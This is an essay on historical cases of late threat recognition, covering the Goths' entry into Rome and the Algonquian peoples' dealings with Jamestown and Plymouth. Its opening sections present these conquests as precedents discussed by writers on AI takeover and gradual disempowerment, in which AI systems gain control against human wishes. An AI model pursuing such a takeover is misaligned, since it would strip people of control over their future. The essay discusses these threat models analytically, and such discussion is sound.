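# Late recognition of threats by societies that were displaced

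## What counts as recognising a threat too late

Late recognition is the charge that the rulers of a conquered society saw the danger from newcomers only after decisive steps that they could no longer undo. Writers have made this charge against British kings who hired Saxon soldiers, Indian princes who licensed English merchants and Chinese emperors who received European envoys as bearers of tribute. In its strongest form, the charge is also an explanation. Rulers had only a few roles for foreigners, and they treated the newcomers as traders, tributaries or recruits. They gave them what that role normally earned, perhaps a warehouse or a grant of land for military service, and kept giving until the newcomers had the means to take the rest. On this account, the rulers misjudged what kind of people they were dealing with, but were not especially weak or ignorant.

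The English East India Company, a London trading firm that ended up governing much of India, is the standard example. For much of the eighteenth century its head office had as few as 35 staff, according to DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, yet by 1803 its private army in India numbered some 200,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's own. In an essay that (Roughly) Daily reprints, the political scientist Allison Stanger states the usual claim strongly, writing that the change was so gradual that "few contemporaries even noticed" sovereignty passing from local rulers to a corporation. This claim can be checked against the letters, petitions and chronicles that people wrote at the time.

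Stanger is mainly concerned with the present. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025), she argues that technology firms, and AI companies in particular, are repeating colonisation at greater speed. Other writers on AI have used the same histories, usually to answer one of two objections to the idea of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes.

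Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to answer the objection that a small newcomer cannot beat a large established power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168. Kokotajlo doesn't think their better weapons fully explain their success. He attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. The local rulers had no such experience and "often badly misjudged the conquistadors". They did not expect Pizarro to kidnap the emperor, and once he had, they thought cooperation would keep the emperor safe. Kokotajlo adds that he is not a historian and that a handful of cases proves nothing about AI.

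The other objection is that people would notice a takeover and stop it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reply "Not necessarily" in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which sets out the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control slipping away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Histories of conquest seem to offer precedents. At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story of Vortigern, the British king who brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries against the Picts and Scots and lost his country to them (transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). Harari said that leaders who want AI to fight their wars do not consider that it might take power from them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an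 essay written with extensive help from an AI system, adds the Manchus, whom a Chinese general let through the Great Wall in 1644 as allies against a rebellion and who stayed to rule. Henry Kissinger had already asked in 2018 whether human history might go the way of the Incas, as *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes.

These writers use the past as illustration and do not establish who in Mexico, Britain or Bengal saw what, and when. Seven episodes, from the Goths' entry into the Roman Empire in 376 to the overthrow of the Hawaiian Kingdom in 1893, have left enough evidence to examine that question fairly precisely.

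### Terms

Much of the disagreement about losing control comes from people using the phrase to mean different things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds the discussion about AI "diverse and divided" on its meaning, and discussion of historical cases needs fixed definitions just as much.

**Displacement** is the lasting loss of a society's control over its land, government or resources to newcomers, whether or not its people survive. Applying this definition requires keeping track of who lost control. In a 2026 essay reported in Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, the historian William Dalrymple concludes from the Company's end that "states can master corporations". The state in this case was Britain, which nationalised the Company's Indian possessions in 1858 after a great rebellion. For an Indian prince, the displacement continued,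 because one British ruler had replaced another.

**Recognition** is a documented judgement by someone in the society that the newcomers could take control. The person must have thought a conquest possible but need not have predicted one. Dislike of foreigners does not count, nor do complaints about their prices or their drunken sailors. Fear of a raid does not count either, because raiders leave rather than take control.

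The **first warning** is the earliest reliable record of such a judgement in a given case.

The **point of no return** is the time after which the society had little chance of reversing its loss. It may come years before the loss is visible. Writing about AI also uses the term. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date to worry about is when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to do much about it, which could be well before any machine holds political power. Societies usually lose control gradually, so a single year is an approximation, and some cases are better described by a range of years.

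Historians have to infer the point of no return by judging what would have happened if people had acted differently, and they differ in these judgements. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics and found that those who were strongly committed to a theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. A historian who believes that guns and ships decide everything will therefore tend to put the point of no return at the first landing, while one who gives more weight to alliances and luck may put it decades later. The two may then disagree about whether a warning given between those dates came too late.

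Recognition also has to be attributed to particular people, such as an emperor, governor, banker or general, rather than to "the Mughals" or "the Qing", because others at the same court disagreed or had different interests. In Mexico, the question of whether "the Mexicans" recognised the threat has no answer, because the peoples there responded to the Spanish in different ways. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies at the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521. Many of those allies resented Aztec rule and wanted to be rid of the Aztecs more than of any other power. Some cities stayed loyal to the capital, some tried to keep out of the war, and some joined Cortés and later left him.

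In Bengal, the ruler and the bankers were divided over the East India Company. The nawab, who ruled the province, seized the Company's base at Calcutta in 1756. Yet Dalrymple (2019) argues in *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* that the Company built its empire partly on Indian credit. A banker who lent to the Company may have understood its ambitions as well as the nawab did and expected to profit from them. His loans are therefore not evidence that either he or the nawab failed to recognise the threat.

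### The four dates

Judging whether a society recognised a threat too late requires four dates: the newcomers' arrival, the first warning, the first organised resistance and the point of no return. Arrival means the start of a settled presence, because people can judge little from a passing ship. Resistance counts as organised when people with some authority act together to limit or remove the newcomers, whether by arms, law or a refusal to sell land. The interval from arrival to warning shows how long people took to see the danger, and the interval from warning to resistance shows how long they took to act on it. Whether either interval was too long depends on when it fell relative to the point of no return.

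In an invented kingdom, foreign merchants land at the port in year 1 and rent a warehouse, which they soon surround with a wall. In year 30 their soldiers fight beside the king's against a neighbour. By year 60 their governor lives in the palace and the king lives on a pension. At least three different histories fit this outline, though a chronicler who knew only this much would write that the king had mistaken conquerors for merchants.

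| | Arrival | First warning | First organised resistance | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Year 1 | Year 45 | Year 50 | Year 40 |
| Knowledge without power | Year 1 | Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 12 |
| Reasonable gamble | Year 1 | Year 8 | Year 50 | Year 40 |

In the history that illustrates blindness to a threat, the merchants take over the customs revenue, which had paid the royal army, in year 40. Nobody on record judges them capable of seizing the kingdom until year 45, so the usual claim that the society recognised the threat too late is correct here.

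From a distance, a society that recognises a threat but lacks the power to stop it looks like one that recognised the threat too late. The harbour master warns the king in year 8. The king attacks the warehouse in year 12, but the merchants' guns sink his fleet, and he is never again strong enough to try. His concessions over the next 48 years look like complacency, although he knows exactly what he is giving up.

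In the gamble, the harbour master gives the same warning in year 8. The king listens but keeps the merchants, because the neighbour is arming and the port dues pay for troops. The merchants' soldiers save his throne in year 30, and he keeps it for another thirty years. His risk turned out badly, but the odds may have looked good when he took it. *The Company-State* (Stern 2011) quotes Thomas Babington Macaulay, one of the Company's own employees. In 1833, long after the Company had become a territorial power, he called it "strange, very strange" that a joint-stock society of traders should have charge of an empire. If this seemed improbable even in hindsight, a ruler who could not know the outcome had some excuse for missing it. Readers who do know it are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened.

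The dates alone do not show whether the king took a gamble or neglected the threat. If he had ignored the harbour master's report, the bottom row of the table would be the same. Telling a gamble from neglect takes evidence of his reasons, such as a council minute or a letter in which he weighs the neighbour against the merchants. The point of no return could also fall in year 3, if the merchants' ships brought a disease that killed most of the army before anyone at court had learned the merchants' language. Every warning would then come too late, and nobody would be to blame.

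The difference between failing to see a threat and being unable to act on it matters because the remedies differ. A good spy might have saved a king who did not see the threat, but a king who knew about it and had no fleet needed ships or an ally.

### Who wrote the warnings down

Judging whether a society recognised a threat too late depends on records, and the records of displacement are poor. The newcomers wrote many of them, and others come from people who looked back on the loss and wanted someone to blame.

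The seizure of Calcutta shows how a story can obscure the evidence of when a society recognised a threat. John Zephaniah Holwell, a survivor, reported that the nawab's men had shut 146 people in a small dungeon and that 123 were dead by morning. UCLA's *Black Hole of Calcutta* treats the episode as a lesson in how repetition builds a historical narrative, and traces how Holwell's story became a basis for portraying Indians as cowardly and despotic. The nawab had attacked a fortified foreign settlement in his own province, and his reasons are the evidence that matters for dating recognition, but they hardly come up in a story about a cruel despot.

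Local chronicles help less than one might hope. *The Fall of the Mughal Empire* notes that Salimullah wrote his Persian history of Bengal on the orders of Henry Vansittart, the British East India Company's governor of the province from 1760 to 1764, and that Francis Gladwin's English translation is incomplete and incorrect.

Official documents can be weak evidence of what a ruler thought. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, in a text that called it "our faithful servants and sincere well-wishers", as a Dalrymple essay on the website Transcend quotes it. Four years later Robert Clive, the Company's governor, told Parliament that the Company were "sovereigns" of a country larger than France and Spain together, in a speech quoted by ProMarket. The wording of the 1765 grant is court formula, from an emperor whose side had lost a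 battle to the Company's army the year before. It shows how a Mughal chancery addressed a grantee but almost nothing about what the emperor thought, so its contrast with Clive's speech is poor evidence that the emperor failed to see the threat.

Vortigern, the favourite example of a ruler who hired his own conquerors, is the weakest case because the sources are too unreliable to establish a first warning. Harari himself called the tale "part myth, part history". The monk Gildas, who gave an early account of the disaster, was writing a sermon in the late fifth or sixth century that blamed the ruin of Britain on the sins of its kings and clergy, so a foolish king suited his argument. The most famous scene, in which the Saxons murder the British nobles at a peace conference, survives only in texts from centuries later, and most historians regard it as a literary invention.

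Such errors can make recognition look earlier or later than it was. A conqueror who wanted to justify a war had reason to report that the natives had long been plotting to expel him, even if they had shown less foresight than that. In his memoirs, the same man might portray them as simple and trusting. Survivors had a motive to remember that they had warned of the threat all along. A dated letter, minute or petition that someone in the society wrote before the outcome was known is therefore better evidence than any number of later speeches. A newcomer's report from the time is also usable, especially if the writer would have found it awkward to admit that local people understood what was happening.

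A lack of recorded warnings is harder to interpret. Many people in these societies debated in councils that kept no minutes, or in languages that had no written form yet, and victors and fires destroyed much of what others wrote. Even if the earliest surviving warning is reliable, it shows only that somebody had seen the danger by that date, and others may have seen it years earlier without leaving a record.

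## Rome and the Goths, 376 to 418

The Goths' entry into the Roman Empire is the earliest of the seven cases, and Roman authors left enough dated writing about it to test whether the Romans recognized the threat late. The Goths were a group of Germanic-speaking peoples who lived north of the lower Danube, the empire's frontier in south-eastern Europe. In 376 many of them asked to cross the river, and Valens, who ruled the eastern half of the empire, agreed. A hundred years later a Gothic king ruled south-western Gaul and much of Spain, and Italy no longer had an emperor.

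When the Romans admitted the Goths, they were following a routine that went back to the Republic, according to Guy Halsall's *Barbarian Migrations and the birth of medieval Europe* (2017). Factions that lost power struggles beyond the frontier often fled to the empire, where the Romans accepted their surrender and settled them. The empire had recognised crossing points, officials who judged the appeals, and communities to which they could assign the newcomers. The state gained farmers and taxpayers for abandoned land, as well as recruits for its best regiments, which left foreign kings with fewer warriors. The risk seemed small because the army had at least 400,000 men, and Halsall thinks that even the largest barbarian confederacy could not have threatened the empire's existence.

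Some outsiders served Rome on looser terms as federates (*foederati*), under a treaty (*foedus*). The term "federates" had long described peoples beyond the frontier who sent troops under their own leaders. By about 400 it also meant soldiers in a new kind of regiment, which the army had filled with Goths living inside the empire. These soldiers often had a closer bond with their Gothic commander than with the government that paid them.

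### The decision of 376

Two Gothic groups, the Tervingi and the Greuthungi, reached the Danube in late summer 376. In traditional accounts, they were fleeing the Huns, nomads who had suddenly arrived from the steppe. Halsall partly blames Valens, who had ravaged Gothic territory between 367 and 369 without winning the victory he wanted, then stopped the customary gifts to the Tervingi and restricted their trade. Their ruler, Athanaric, had failed to protect them, and a civil war followed in which the Huns intervened. Athanaric retreated to the mountains, while his opponents Fritigern and Alavivus led their followers to the river. A frontier official would have seen the losing side in a barbarian quarrel making a familiar request for refuge, though in unusually large numbers.

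Valens was far away, preparing for war with Persia. The fullest account of what happened at his court is the *Res Gestae*, a history that Ammianus Marcellinus, a retired army officer, finished around 390. He writes that people at first dismissed the news, because those at a distance usually heard of wars in that region only when they were over. Then Gothic envoys arrived, and their request "caused more joy than fear". Courtiers congratulated Valens on an unexpected supply of young soldiers. They also expected the treasury to gain, because every province owed the army recruits each year and could pay in gold instead if Goths filled the ranks.

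Valens admitted the Tervingi and ordered officials to give them food and fields in Thrace, the region south of the river. He refused the Greuthungi. For several days and nights officials ferried people over in boats, rafts and hollowed tree trunks. Rain had swollen the river, and many of those who tried to swim drowned. The officials tried to count the arrivals but gave up. They apparently had orders to disarm the Tervingi and escort them inland, but Halsall thinks they had too few troops to do that while keeping the Greuthungi out.

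Food then ran short. Two commanders, Lupicinus and Maximus, collected dogs and traded them to the starving Goths for slaves, one slave per dog. Some of the slaves were chieftains' sons. Early in 377 Lupicinus invited the Gothic leaders to dinner and ordered his men to kill their guards. Fritigern escaped, and the Tervingi began burning country houses. Ammianus Marcellinus writes that Lupicinus hastily gathered his soldiers and marched out against them. The Tervingi defeated him. Meanwhile, the Greuthungi, whom nobody was now watching, had crossed the river on their own.

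Valens broke off his Persian campaign to deal with the revolt in person. His nephew Gratian, the western emperor, was bringing reinforcements, but Valens did not want to share the glory. On 9 August 378 he attacked near Adrianople, in what is now European Turkey. The Goths killed him and destroyed two-thirds of the eastern field army. *The Battle of Adrianople* (Kulikowski, 2006) calls this the worst military disaster of the imperial era.

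Ammianus's account of the delighted courtiers is the main evidence that Rome missed a threat in 376, but he is not a neutral witness. He wrote with Adrianople in mind. He remarks that the ferrymen took care to leave behind no "future destroyer of the Roman state", not even a dying one, a joke that depends on hindsight. He was also a pagan, and Kulikowski argues in *Theodosius and the Goths* that he ended his history with the battle as a coded attack on the Christians, whom he blamed for the empire's decline. Portraying a Christian court as foolish would have served that purpose. Yet Ammianus also calls the Goths blameless at the time of their arrival and names the two commanders' greed as the source of all the later evils, which is hard to reconcile with the view that admitting the Goths was itself the fatal mistake.

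In *Visigoths and the fall of Rome*, Peter Heather doubts that Valens was pleased at all. Valens's field army was in the east, and he had too few troops in the Balkans to control both groups, so he let one in and tried to keep the other out. An emperor whose legitimacy rested on victory could not admit that barbarians had forced him to do this, so his court had to present the crossing as a windfall. If Heather is right, the courtiers' speeches, like the Mughal grant of 1765, are weak evidence of what the ruler thought.

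Halsall disagrees that Rome was compelled to admit the Goths and thinks that its forces could have kept everyone out. Kulikowski thinks the admission followed a procedure that had worked for centuries, but that officials then bungled it. Rome's refusal to admit the Greuthungi fits Heather's view better, since a court that thought only of recruits and gold would have welcomed them too. But the refusal shows only that somebody thought the army could not handle two groups. Ammianus mentions nobody in 376 who thought the Goths could take control of Roman territory.

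### The peace of 382 and its critics

Theodosius, who succeeded Valens in the East, had to build a new army. In 379 Themistius, a philosopher and senator who made speeches for several emperors, praised him for turning farmers into a terror to the barbarians and for sending miners to dig for iron instead of gold. According to Heather, this army collapsed in the summer of 380. Hunger and attrition were also weakening the Goths, and the two sides made peace in 382.

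Historians disagree about what was new in the settlement of 382. *Barbarians and Politics at the Court of Arcadius* (Cameron and Long 1993) follows the usual account, in which Theodosius let the Goths live on Roman land under their own laws and chieftains. Earlier emperors had normally broken up the groups they admitted, but large numbers of these Goths stayed together near the Danube. Halsall calls the semi-independent Gothic territory a myth. He points out that all the contemporary sources describe a surrender, and that the first author to mention a treaty, Jordanes, wrote nearly two hundred years later. Heather considers the evidence for a treaty overwhelming. Cedilnik, in *Sklenitev rimsko-gotske mirovne pogodbe leta 382*, blames the uncertainty on the sources, which are few and superficial. The dispute matters for recognition because Romans could have noticed that a self-governing armed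 people inside the frontier was new, but if the Goths simply surrendered and dispersed, nobody in 382 had much reason for alarm.

In January 383 Themistius defended the peace with the Goths, asking whether it was better to fill Thrace with corpses or with farmers. He said travellers had told him that the Goths were already turning their swords and breastplates into hoes and pruning hooks. *Immigration Policies in the Age of Theodosius* (Salvo 2015) prints this passage alongside his speech of 379, in which he praised the war that Theodosius was then fighting. Theodosius later appointed him prefect of Constantinople. His speeches are therefore good evidence of the official line but weak evidence of anyone's private opinion, including his own.

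Themistius did have an argument, though, since the eastern army was too weak to win a war outright and the record of earlier newcomers was encouraging. He mentioned the Galatians, who had once invaded Asia Minor and now paid taxes like everyone else. In a passage that Kahlos (2023) quotes, he promised that the Goths would do the same and would soon share meals, campaigns and public duties with the Romans.

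The peace more or less held until Theodosius died in January 395. He left the East to Arcadius, who was about eighteen, and the West to Honorius, who was ten, and ministers and generals governed for both. Alaric, a young Gothic leader, revolted in the same year and ravaged Thrace and then Greece. Eutropius, a eunuch who dominated the eastern court, eventually bought him off by making him commanding general in Illyricum, the region of the western Balkans that he had been plundering.

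*On Imperial Rule*, a speech Synesius addressed to Arcadius about 398, best meets the definition of a warning and is the best candidate for the first one, 22 years after the crossing. Synesius, a philosopher from Cyrene in what is now Libya, was in Constantinople as his city's envoy. He told Arcadius that a shepherd must not mix wolves with his dogs, even if he caught them as whelps and they seem tame. He argued that a state has no guarantee of the good conduct of men who did not grow up under its laws, and that if it arms them, they "will fall upon us the first moment they think the attempt likely to succeed". He added that where soldiers are foreign and civilians are unarmed, the soldiers need only a slight excuse to demand mastery.

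Synesius warned that Gothic slaves, whom even humble households owned, could join the Gothic soldiers as other slaves had once joined Spartacus. He proposed barring Goths from the council and from command, and recruiting Romans, including craftsmen and philosophers. The emperor could then drive the Goths back over the Danube or make them work the land. Cameron and Long say that critics like him had no workable alternative. Arcadius had Gothic soldiers because the empire had lost so many other soldiers, and he would have needed an army to get rid of them.

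Synesius had his own reasons to write, since he had come to win favours for Cyrene and needed friends at court. The introduction to the online translation, *Synesius, On Imperial Rule*, suggests that courtiers such as Aurelian, who became chief minister in 399, may have used "a dispensable philosopher" to make their case. Long argues in *The Wolf and the Lion* that Synesius meant the speech for a sympathetic private audience, so Arcadius may never have heard it. Complaining about barbarians was also a convenient way to attack Eutropius, a minister who employed them, so it is hard to tell how much Synesius feared the Goths and how much he wanted Eutropius removed.

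Events soon seemed to prove him right. In April 400 Gaïnas, a Gothic general in Roman service, marched to Chalcedon, across the strait from Constantinople, and forced Arcadius to hand over Aurelian and two others. In July, as Gaïnas was withdrawing his men from the city, crowds killed thousands of the Goths still inside, burning many of them in a church. Fravitta, the general who then defeated Gaïnas at sea, was also a Goth. Although he had stayed loyal to the emperor, his enemies at court killed him.

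### Alaric, Rome and Aquitaine

In Halsall's view, Alaric wanted a high command and influence at court, which other generals of barbarian birth already had, rather than a kingdom of his own. But the eastern and western governments both claimed Illyricum, and whenever the province changed hands or a ministry fell, he lost his legal position. He called himself king of the Goths when he had no Roman title to use.

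Alaric invaded Italy in 401. Stilicho, the general who governed the West for Honorius, fought him and later tried to employ him. In 408 Honorius's officials executed Stilicho, and Romans in Italy massacred barbarians, including the wives and children of Gothic recruits. Many of the recruits went over to Alaric, and a large number of slaves joined him when he camped outside Rome. Synesius had predicted that slaves would join the enemy, but not that Romans who shared his fears would drive loyal troops to do the same.

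In 409 Alaric and the Roman senate set up a rival emperor, Priscus Attalus. This did not get Alaric the command he wanted, so he deposed Attalus to negotiate with Honorius. When those talks failed too, his men sacked Rome on 24 August 410. Alaric died the same year. His successor, Athaulf, married into the imperial family, but the marriage was brief.

By 416 Honorius's general Constantius had defeated the usurpers in Gaul and forced the Goths to submit. He sent them to Spain to fight the Vandals and Alans, who had crossed the Rhine ten years earlier, and by 418 he had withdrawn them to Aquitaine and settled them along the Garonne. Historians still disagree about whether the Goths received land or a share of its taxes. Heather calls the terms unprecedentedly generous and says the government wanted a counterweight to the other invaders. Halsall describes Constantius stationing an army where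 it was useful, and he thinks the first treaty to recognise any Gothic autonomy may date from 439. The policy looked like a success at the time, and the Christian historian Orosius, finishing his work in 417, believed that Rome had survived this crisis as it had survived others.

### Who missed what

Heather traces the Goths of Aquitaine to a union of the Tervingi and Greuthungi, which Alaric enlarged with deserting soldiers and slaves, many of them former followers of Radagaisus, another Gothic king who had attacked Italy. Halsall sees less continuity and holds that the group that crossed the Danube in 376 ceased to exist after 382. On both accounts, the power that eventually took over south-western Gaul formed on Roman soil during Roman wars, so a Roman could have foreseen it in 376 only by foreseeing most of the next forty years.

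Heather nonetheless blames the western empire's collapse mainly on outsiders. He rejects the idea that Rome was already failing, because archaeologists dating pottery turned up by ploughing have found that farming flourished across most of the empire in the fourth century. In his account, fighting ruined farmland, where the government had to cut taxes by up to 90 per cent for five years or more, and lost provinces paid nothing. About 40 per cent of the western field army's units disappeared in the 25 years before 420, and the government replaced them by reclassifying frontier garrisons. The Vandals took the richest provinces, in North Africa, in 439. In his view, the collapse became irreversible in the later 460s, when the government no longer had enough troops to stop barbarian kings from dividing up what was left. Heather attributes the emperors' concessions to military defeat much more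 than to ignorance of the danger.

Walter Goffart, in *Barbarian Tides*, sees much less of a contest. The empire promoted military talent from any background and settled many barbarians without displacing the Roman residents. In a line quoted in an online discussion, *The techniques of accomodation*, he called Rome's fall "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". If so, the emperors took a risk that had often worked before, and it is difficult to name a date by which it had failed. Heather replies that, of the major groups that entered between about 375 and 420, he finds evidence of permission only for the Tervingi and for three boatloads of Anglo-Saxons, perhaps a hundred men. The rest, possibly more than 100,000 people including dependants, came uninvited.

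That is a strong objection to accommodation as an account of how the newcomers arrived, but a weaker one to Goffart's account of how Romans lived with them afterwards. Sidonius Apollinaris, a Gallic aristocrat, worked contentedly with Gothic kings in the 450s and 460s, while they still acted within the empire. When King Euric began conquering land for himself in the late 460s, Sidonius resisted, then gave in and sent him a poem praising his greatness. Sidonius recognised the threat when the king's aims changed, but by then, on Heather's dating, it was too late to do much about it.

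In *Why do we need barbarians* (2011), Halsall blames the collapse on Roman civil war and counts the barbarians among its effects, not its causes. Emperors correctly judged that a Roman army was more dangerous to them than any invader, so they dealt with Roman rivals first. But western armies kept destroying each other, and the frontier was largely unguarded when the Vandals and Alans crossed the Rhine. The army's missing 40 per cent fits this explanation about as well as it fits Heather's, because a list of lost units doesn't show who destroyed them. If Halsall is right, Synesius was watching the wrong people, because the danger came from ambitious Romans.

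The two historians nearly agree on when the loss became final. Halsall thinks recovery was far from impossible even in 471, only a few years after Heather's limit. *El Mediterráneo occidental 410-430 entre herejes y bárbaros* (2019) puts the point of no return much earlier, between 410 and 430. Synesius gave his speech twelve years before even the earliest of these dates, and Roman armies had been fighting the Goths since 377, so by this measure neither the warning nor the resistance came too late. However, Synesius was addressing the eastern court, which kept its empire for another thousand years. The western government lost its provinces, and in 398 the two courts were barely cooperating.

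## Algonquian peoples and the English colonies, 1607 to 1676

In May 1607, 104 English colonists settled at Jamestown, in what is now Virginia. In 1620, others founded Plymouth, in what is now Massachusetts. The peoples living around both colonies spoke related Algonquian languages, and for some years they could have destroyed either settlement. By 1676 the English controlled eastern Virginia and most of southern New England.

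Almost all the evidence about what Native leaders thought comes from English writers. Historians usually infer Native aims from actions that the English recorded but often did not understand, as Helen Rountree describes in *Jamestown, from the Powhatan's perspective*.

### Powhatan's plan for Jamestown

Jamestown stood inside Tsenacommacah, a chiefdom of about 15,000 people ruled by Wahunsenacawh, whom the English called Powhatan. He had built the chiefdom largely by conquest, and he kept the loyalty of district chiefs partly by giving them copper and other rare goods. Some districts wanted to break away, and he had enemies to the north and west.

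Wahunsenacawh also knew something about Europeans. Around 1570, the people of the district where Jamestown later stood had killed a party of Spanish missionaries, and Spanish ships had returned to take revenge. Shelby Callaway (2015), in *Wahunsonacock’s Gambit*, argues that Wahunsenacawh let the English stay because he wanted to make them a subordinate town that would supply him with copper and weapons. If he drove them out, they might take their guns to his enemies.

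Within two weeks of the landing, about 200 warriors attacked the settlement and killed two men. At the same time, chiefs further upriver were feasting the colony's leaders. Callaway thinks the attack and the feasts were part of one policy to push the colonists towards the centre of the chiefdom, where Wahunsenacawh could watch them and control their trade. In December, Wahunsenacawh's brother Opechancanough captured John Smith, a captain who had been buying food for the colony. Wahunsenacawh made Smith a district chief, offered him a town called Capahowasicke and asked for two cannons and a grindstone in return. Fewer than 40 colonists were still alive that winter, and they depended on Wahunsenacawh's people for food.

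Some of this is inference. Callaway argues that 200 archers could have killed far more than two men if they had wanted to, but cannon fire from the English ships drove them off, so they may have tried and failed. The offer of a town is better evidence. Smith described it in 1608, and Wahunsenacawh had done much the same with the Kecoughtans, whom he conquered in the 1590s and moved to land where he could control them.

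Smith never moved to Capahowasicke or sent the cannons. He spent the summer of 1608 exploring Chesapeake Bay and trading with peoples whom Wahunsenacawh wanted to keep away from the English. By winter Wahunsenacawh had ordered his chiefs to stop selling the colonists food.

The best candidate for a first warning in Virginia dates from January 1609, about twenty months after the landing, when about 200 colonists were living there. Smith had come to ask the ruler Wahunsenacawh for corn. In a speech that Smith printed in 1624, Wahunsenacawh told him of a report from unnamed members of the Nansemonds, a people near the mouth of the river, "that you are come to destroy my Country". Legends of America's *Virginia’s Early Relations With Native Americans* quotes him as saying that the English "invade my people, possess my country", but cautions that Smith was hardly an unbiased reporter. Wahunsenacawh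 was also bargaining, since he wanted guns for his corn. But part of the speech was already in print by 1612, so Smith did not invent all of it after the later wars.

### The siege of 1609 and 1610

Organised resistance began the same year. Wahunsenacawh moved his capital out of English reach, and his warriors killed colonists who strayed from the fort. More settlers had arrived over the summer, bringing the colony to about 500. By Callaway's count, fewer than 60 were left in the spring. Encyclopedia Virginia's *The Starving Time* reports that about three-quarters of the colonists died that winter, mostly from hunger and related disease.

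In June 1610 the survivors boarded their ships and abandoned Jamestown. They were still on the river when they met a fleet bringing supplies and a new governor, Lord De La Warr, who ordered them back.

Wahunsenacawh came very close to getting rid of the English, but he never stormed the fort. English officials assumed that he was waiting for the colonists to starve. Callaway suspects he still hoped they would submit. Virtual Jamestown also holds that the colony survived only because he did not attack it outright, mistakenly believing he could absorb it. Even a massacre might not have ended the colony, because De La Warr's fleet was already on its way.

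The new governors fought differently, burning towns and taking or destroying crops. In 1611 several hundred well-armed men arrived from England. Two years later the English kidnapped Wahunsenacawh's daughter Pocahontas, and in 1614 the two sides made peace.

Callaway rejects the explanation that the Powhatans "realized it too late" because he thinks it gives them too little credit as statesmen. The record of 1609 supports him, since Wahunsenacawh spoke of the danger and acted on it within months. But Callaway also says that Wahunsenacawh misunderstood English plans for permanent settlement and underestimated how many of their own people the English would sacrifice to make the colony work. The second mistake was harder to avoid, because nobody in London could have told the man he sent there in 1608 how much money and how many lives investors would give up for a colony that kept failing.

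### Tobacco and the attacks of 1622 and 1644

After 1614, settlers found that they could sell tobacco in England, and the Virginia Company, which ran the colony, began to grant land to people who paid for a settler's passage. Colonists had needed Native people as customers and suppliers, but now they needed Native fields to grow tobacco. The Jamestown-Yorktown Foundation's *1622 Powhatan Offensive at Jamestown* describes how Company officials encouraged colonists to spread out along the James River, which pushed Native people off their land.

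Opechancanough, who had taken over from his ageing brother, spent these years reassuring the English. He listened to sermons and invited colonists to settle on unoccupied land. Smith's *The massacre upon the two and twentieth of March* reports that George Thorpe, a colonist who hoped to convert him, built him an English house, and that Opechancanough enjoyed the lock so much that he turned the key a hundred times a day. In mid-March 1622 he told an English messenger that the sky would fall before he broke the peace.

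On the morning of 22 March his men came to English houses unarmed, with deer, turkeys and fruit to sell, and in some places sat down to breakfast with the colonists. Then they killed 347 people, mostly with the victims' own tools. Thorpe's servant had sensed danger and told him, but Thorpe did not believe the warning. Jamestown escaped because a Native man who lived with the colonist Richard Pace told him of the plan during the night, and Pace rowed across the river to alert the governor.

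The attack killed about 28 per cent of the colonists if there were about 1,250 of them, the figure given in World History Encyclopedia. Smith repeated a report that eleven-twelfths had survived, but that would require a population of more than 4,000, and a census in 1624 and 1625 counted only 1,227. The census also helps to explain why the attack failed. Hunger and disease killed hundreds more colonists in the following months, but within three years new arrivals had brought the colony almost back to its former size.

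Historians disagree about what Opechancanough wanted. Following the anthropologist Frederic Gleach, Callaway thinks Opechancanough meant to force the English back into a subordinate place, but allows that their departure would also have satisfied him. Opechancanough told the chief of the Patawomecks, a people on the Potomac River, that within two months no Englishman would remain in the country, but he was trying to win back an ally and had reason to promise a great deal. The season fits a more limited aim. Slavery and Remembrance points out that if the English had retreated to Jamestown in March, his people could have recovered their fields in time to plant them.

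In Callaway's view, Opechancanough assumed that the English still needed trading partners. The colonists' response suggests that they no longer did. Smith wrote that the colonists could now take the Indians' cleared fields, which would save them the work of felling trees.

Opechancanough attacked again in April 1644. *1644 VA 3rd Powhatan War* (General Society of Colonial Wars, 2025) gives the death toll as 400, about a twelfth of the colonists, which implies a population of nearly 5,000. Other estimates of the colony's population run to 8,000 or more, and *Powhatans attack English colonists along James River, VA* (Blanchard, 2024) lists reference works with death tolls from 300 to more than 500. By any of these figures, the attack killed a smaller share of the colonists than the one in 1622. English troops destroyed Powhatan towns and built forts along the rivers. In 1646 they captured Opechancanough,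 by then too old to walk unaided, and a guard shot him.

Virtual Jamestown dates the end of the Algonquians' military superiority to the late 1620s, when settler numbers rose. That is a reasonable latest date for the point of no return in Virginia. A historian who stresses England's ability to replace its losses would choose an earlier date, perhaps the arrival of De La Warr's fleet in 1610. The siege came in time by either date, but the attack of 1622 came in time only if the later one is right.

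### Massasoit's alliance

The decisive event in New England was an epidemic that struck between 1616 and 1619, before the colonists arrived. It killed most of the people in many coastal villages, including those of the Wampanoag, who lived around the future site of Plymouth. It largely spared their rivals, the Narragansett, who lived across the bay to the west. Massasoit, the leading Wampanoag sachem, or chief, had lost most of his warriors and now faced a neighbour that had kept its own.

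The Plymouth colonists had reason to want an ally, because about half of the Mayflower's 102 passengers died in the first winter. The Baldwin Project retells how the colonists received Massasoit in March 1621 with a drummer, a trumpeter and a green rug. The two sides promised not to harm each other and to help each other if attacked. The colonists reported that Massasoit valued their guns as protection against the Narragansett.

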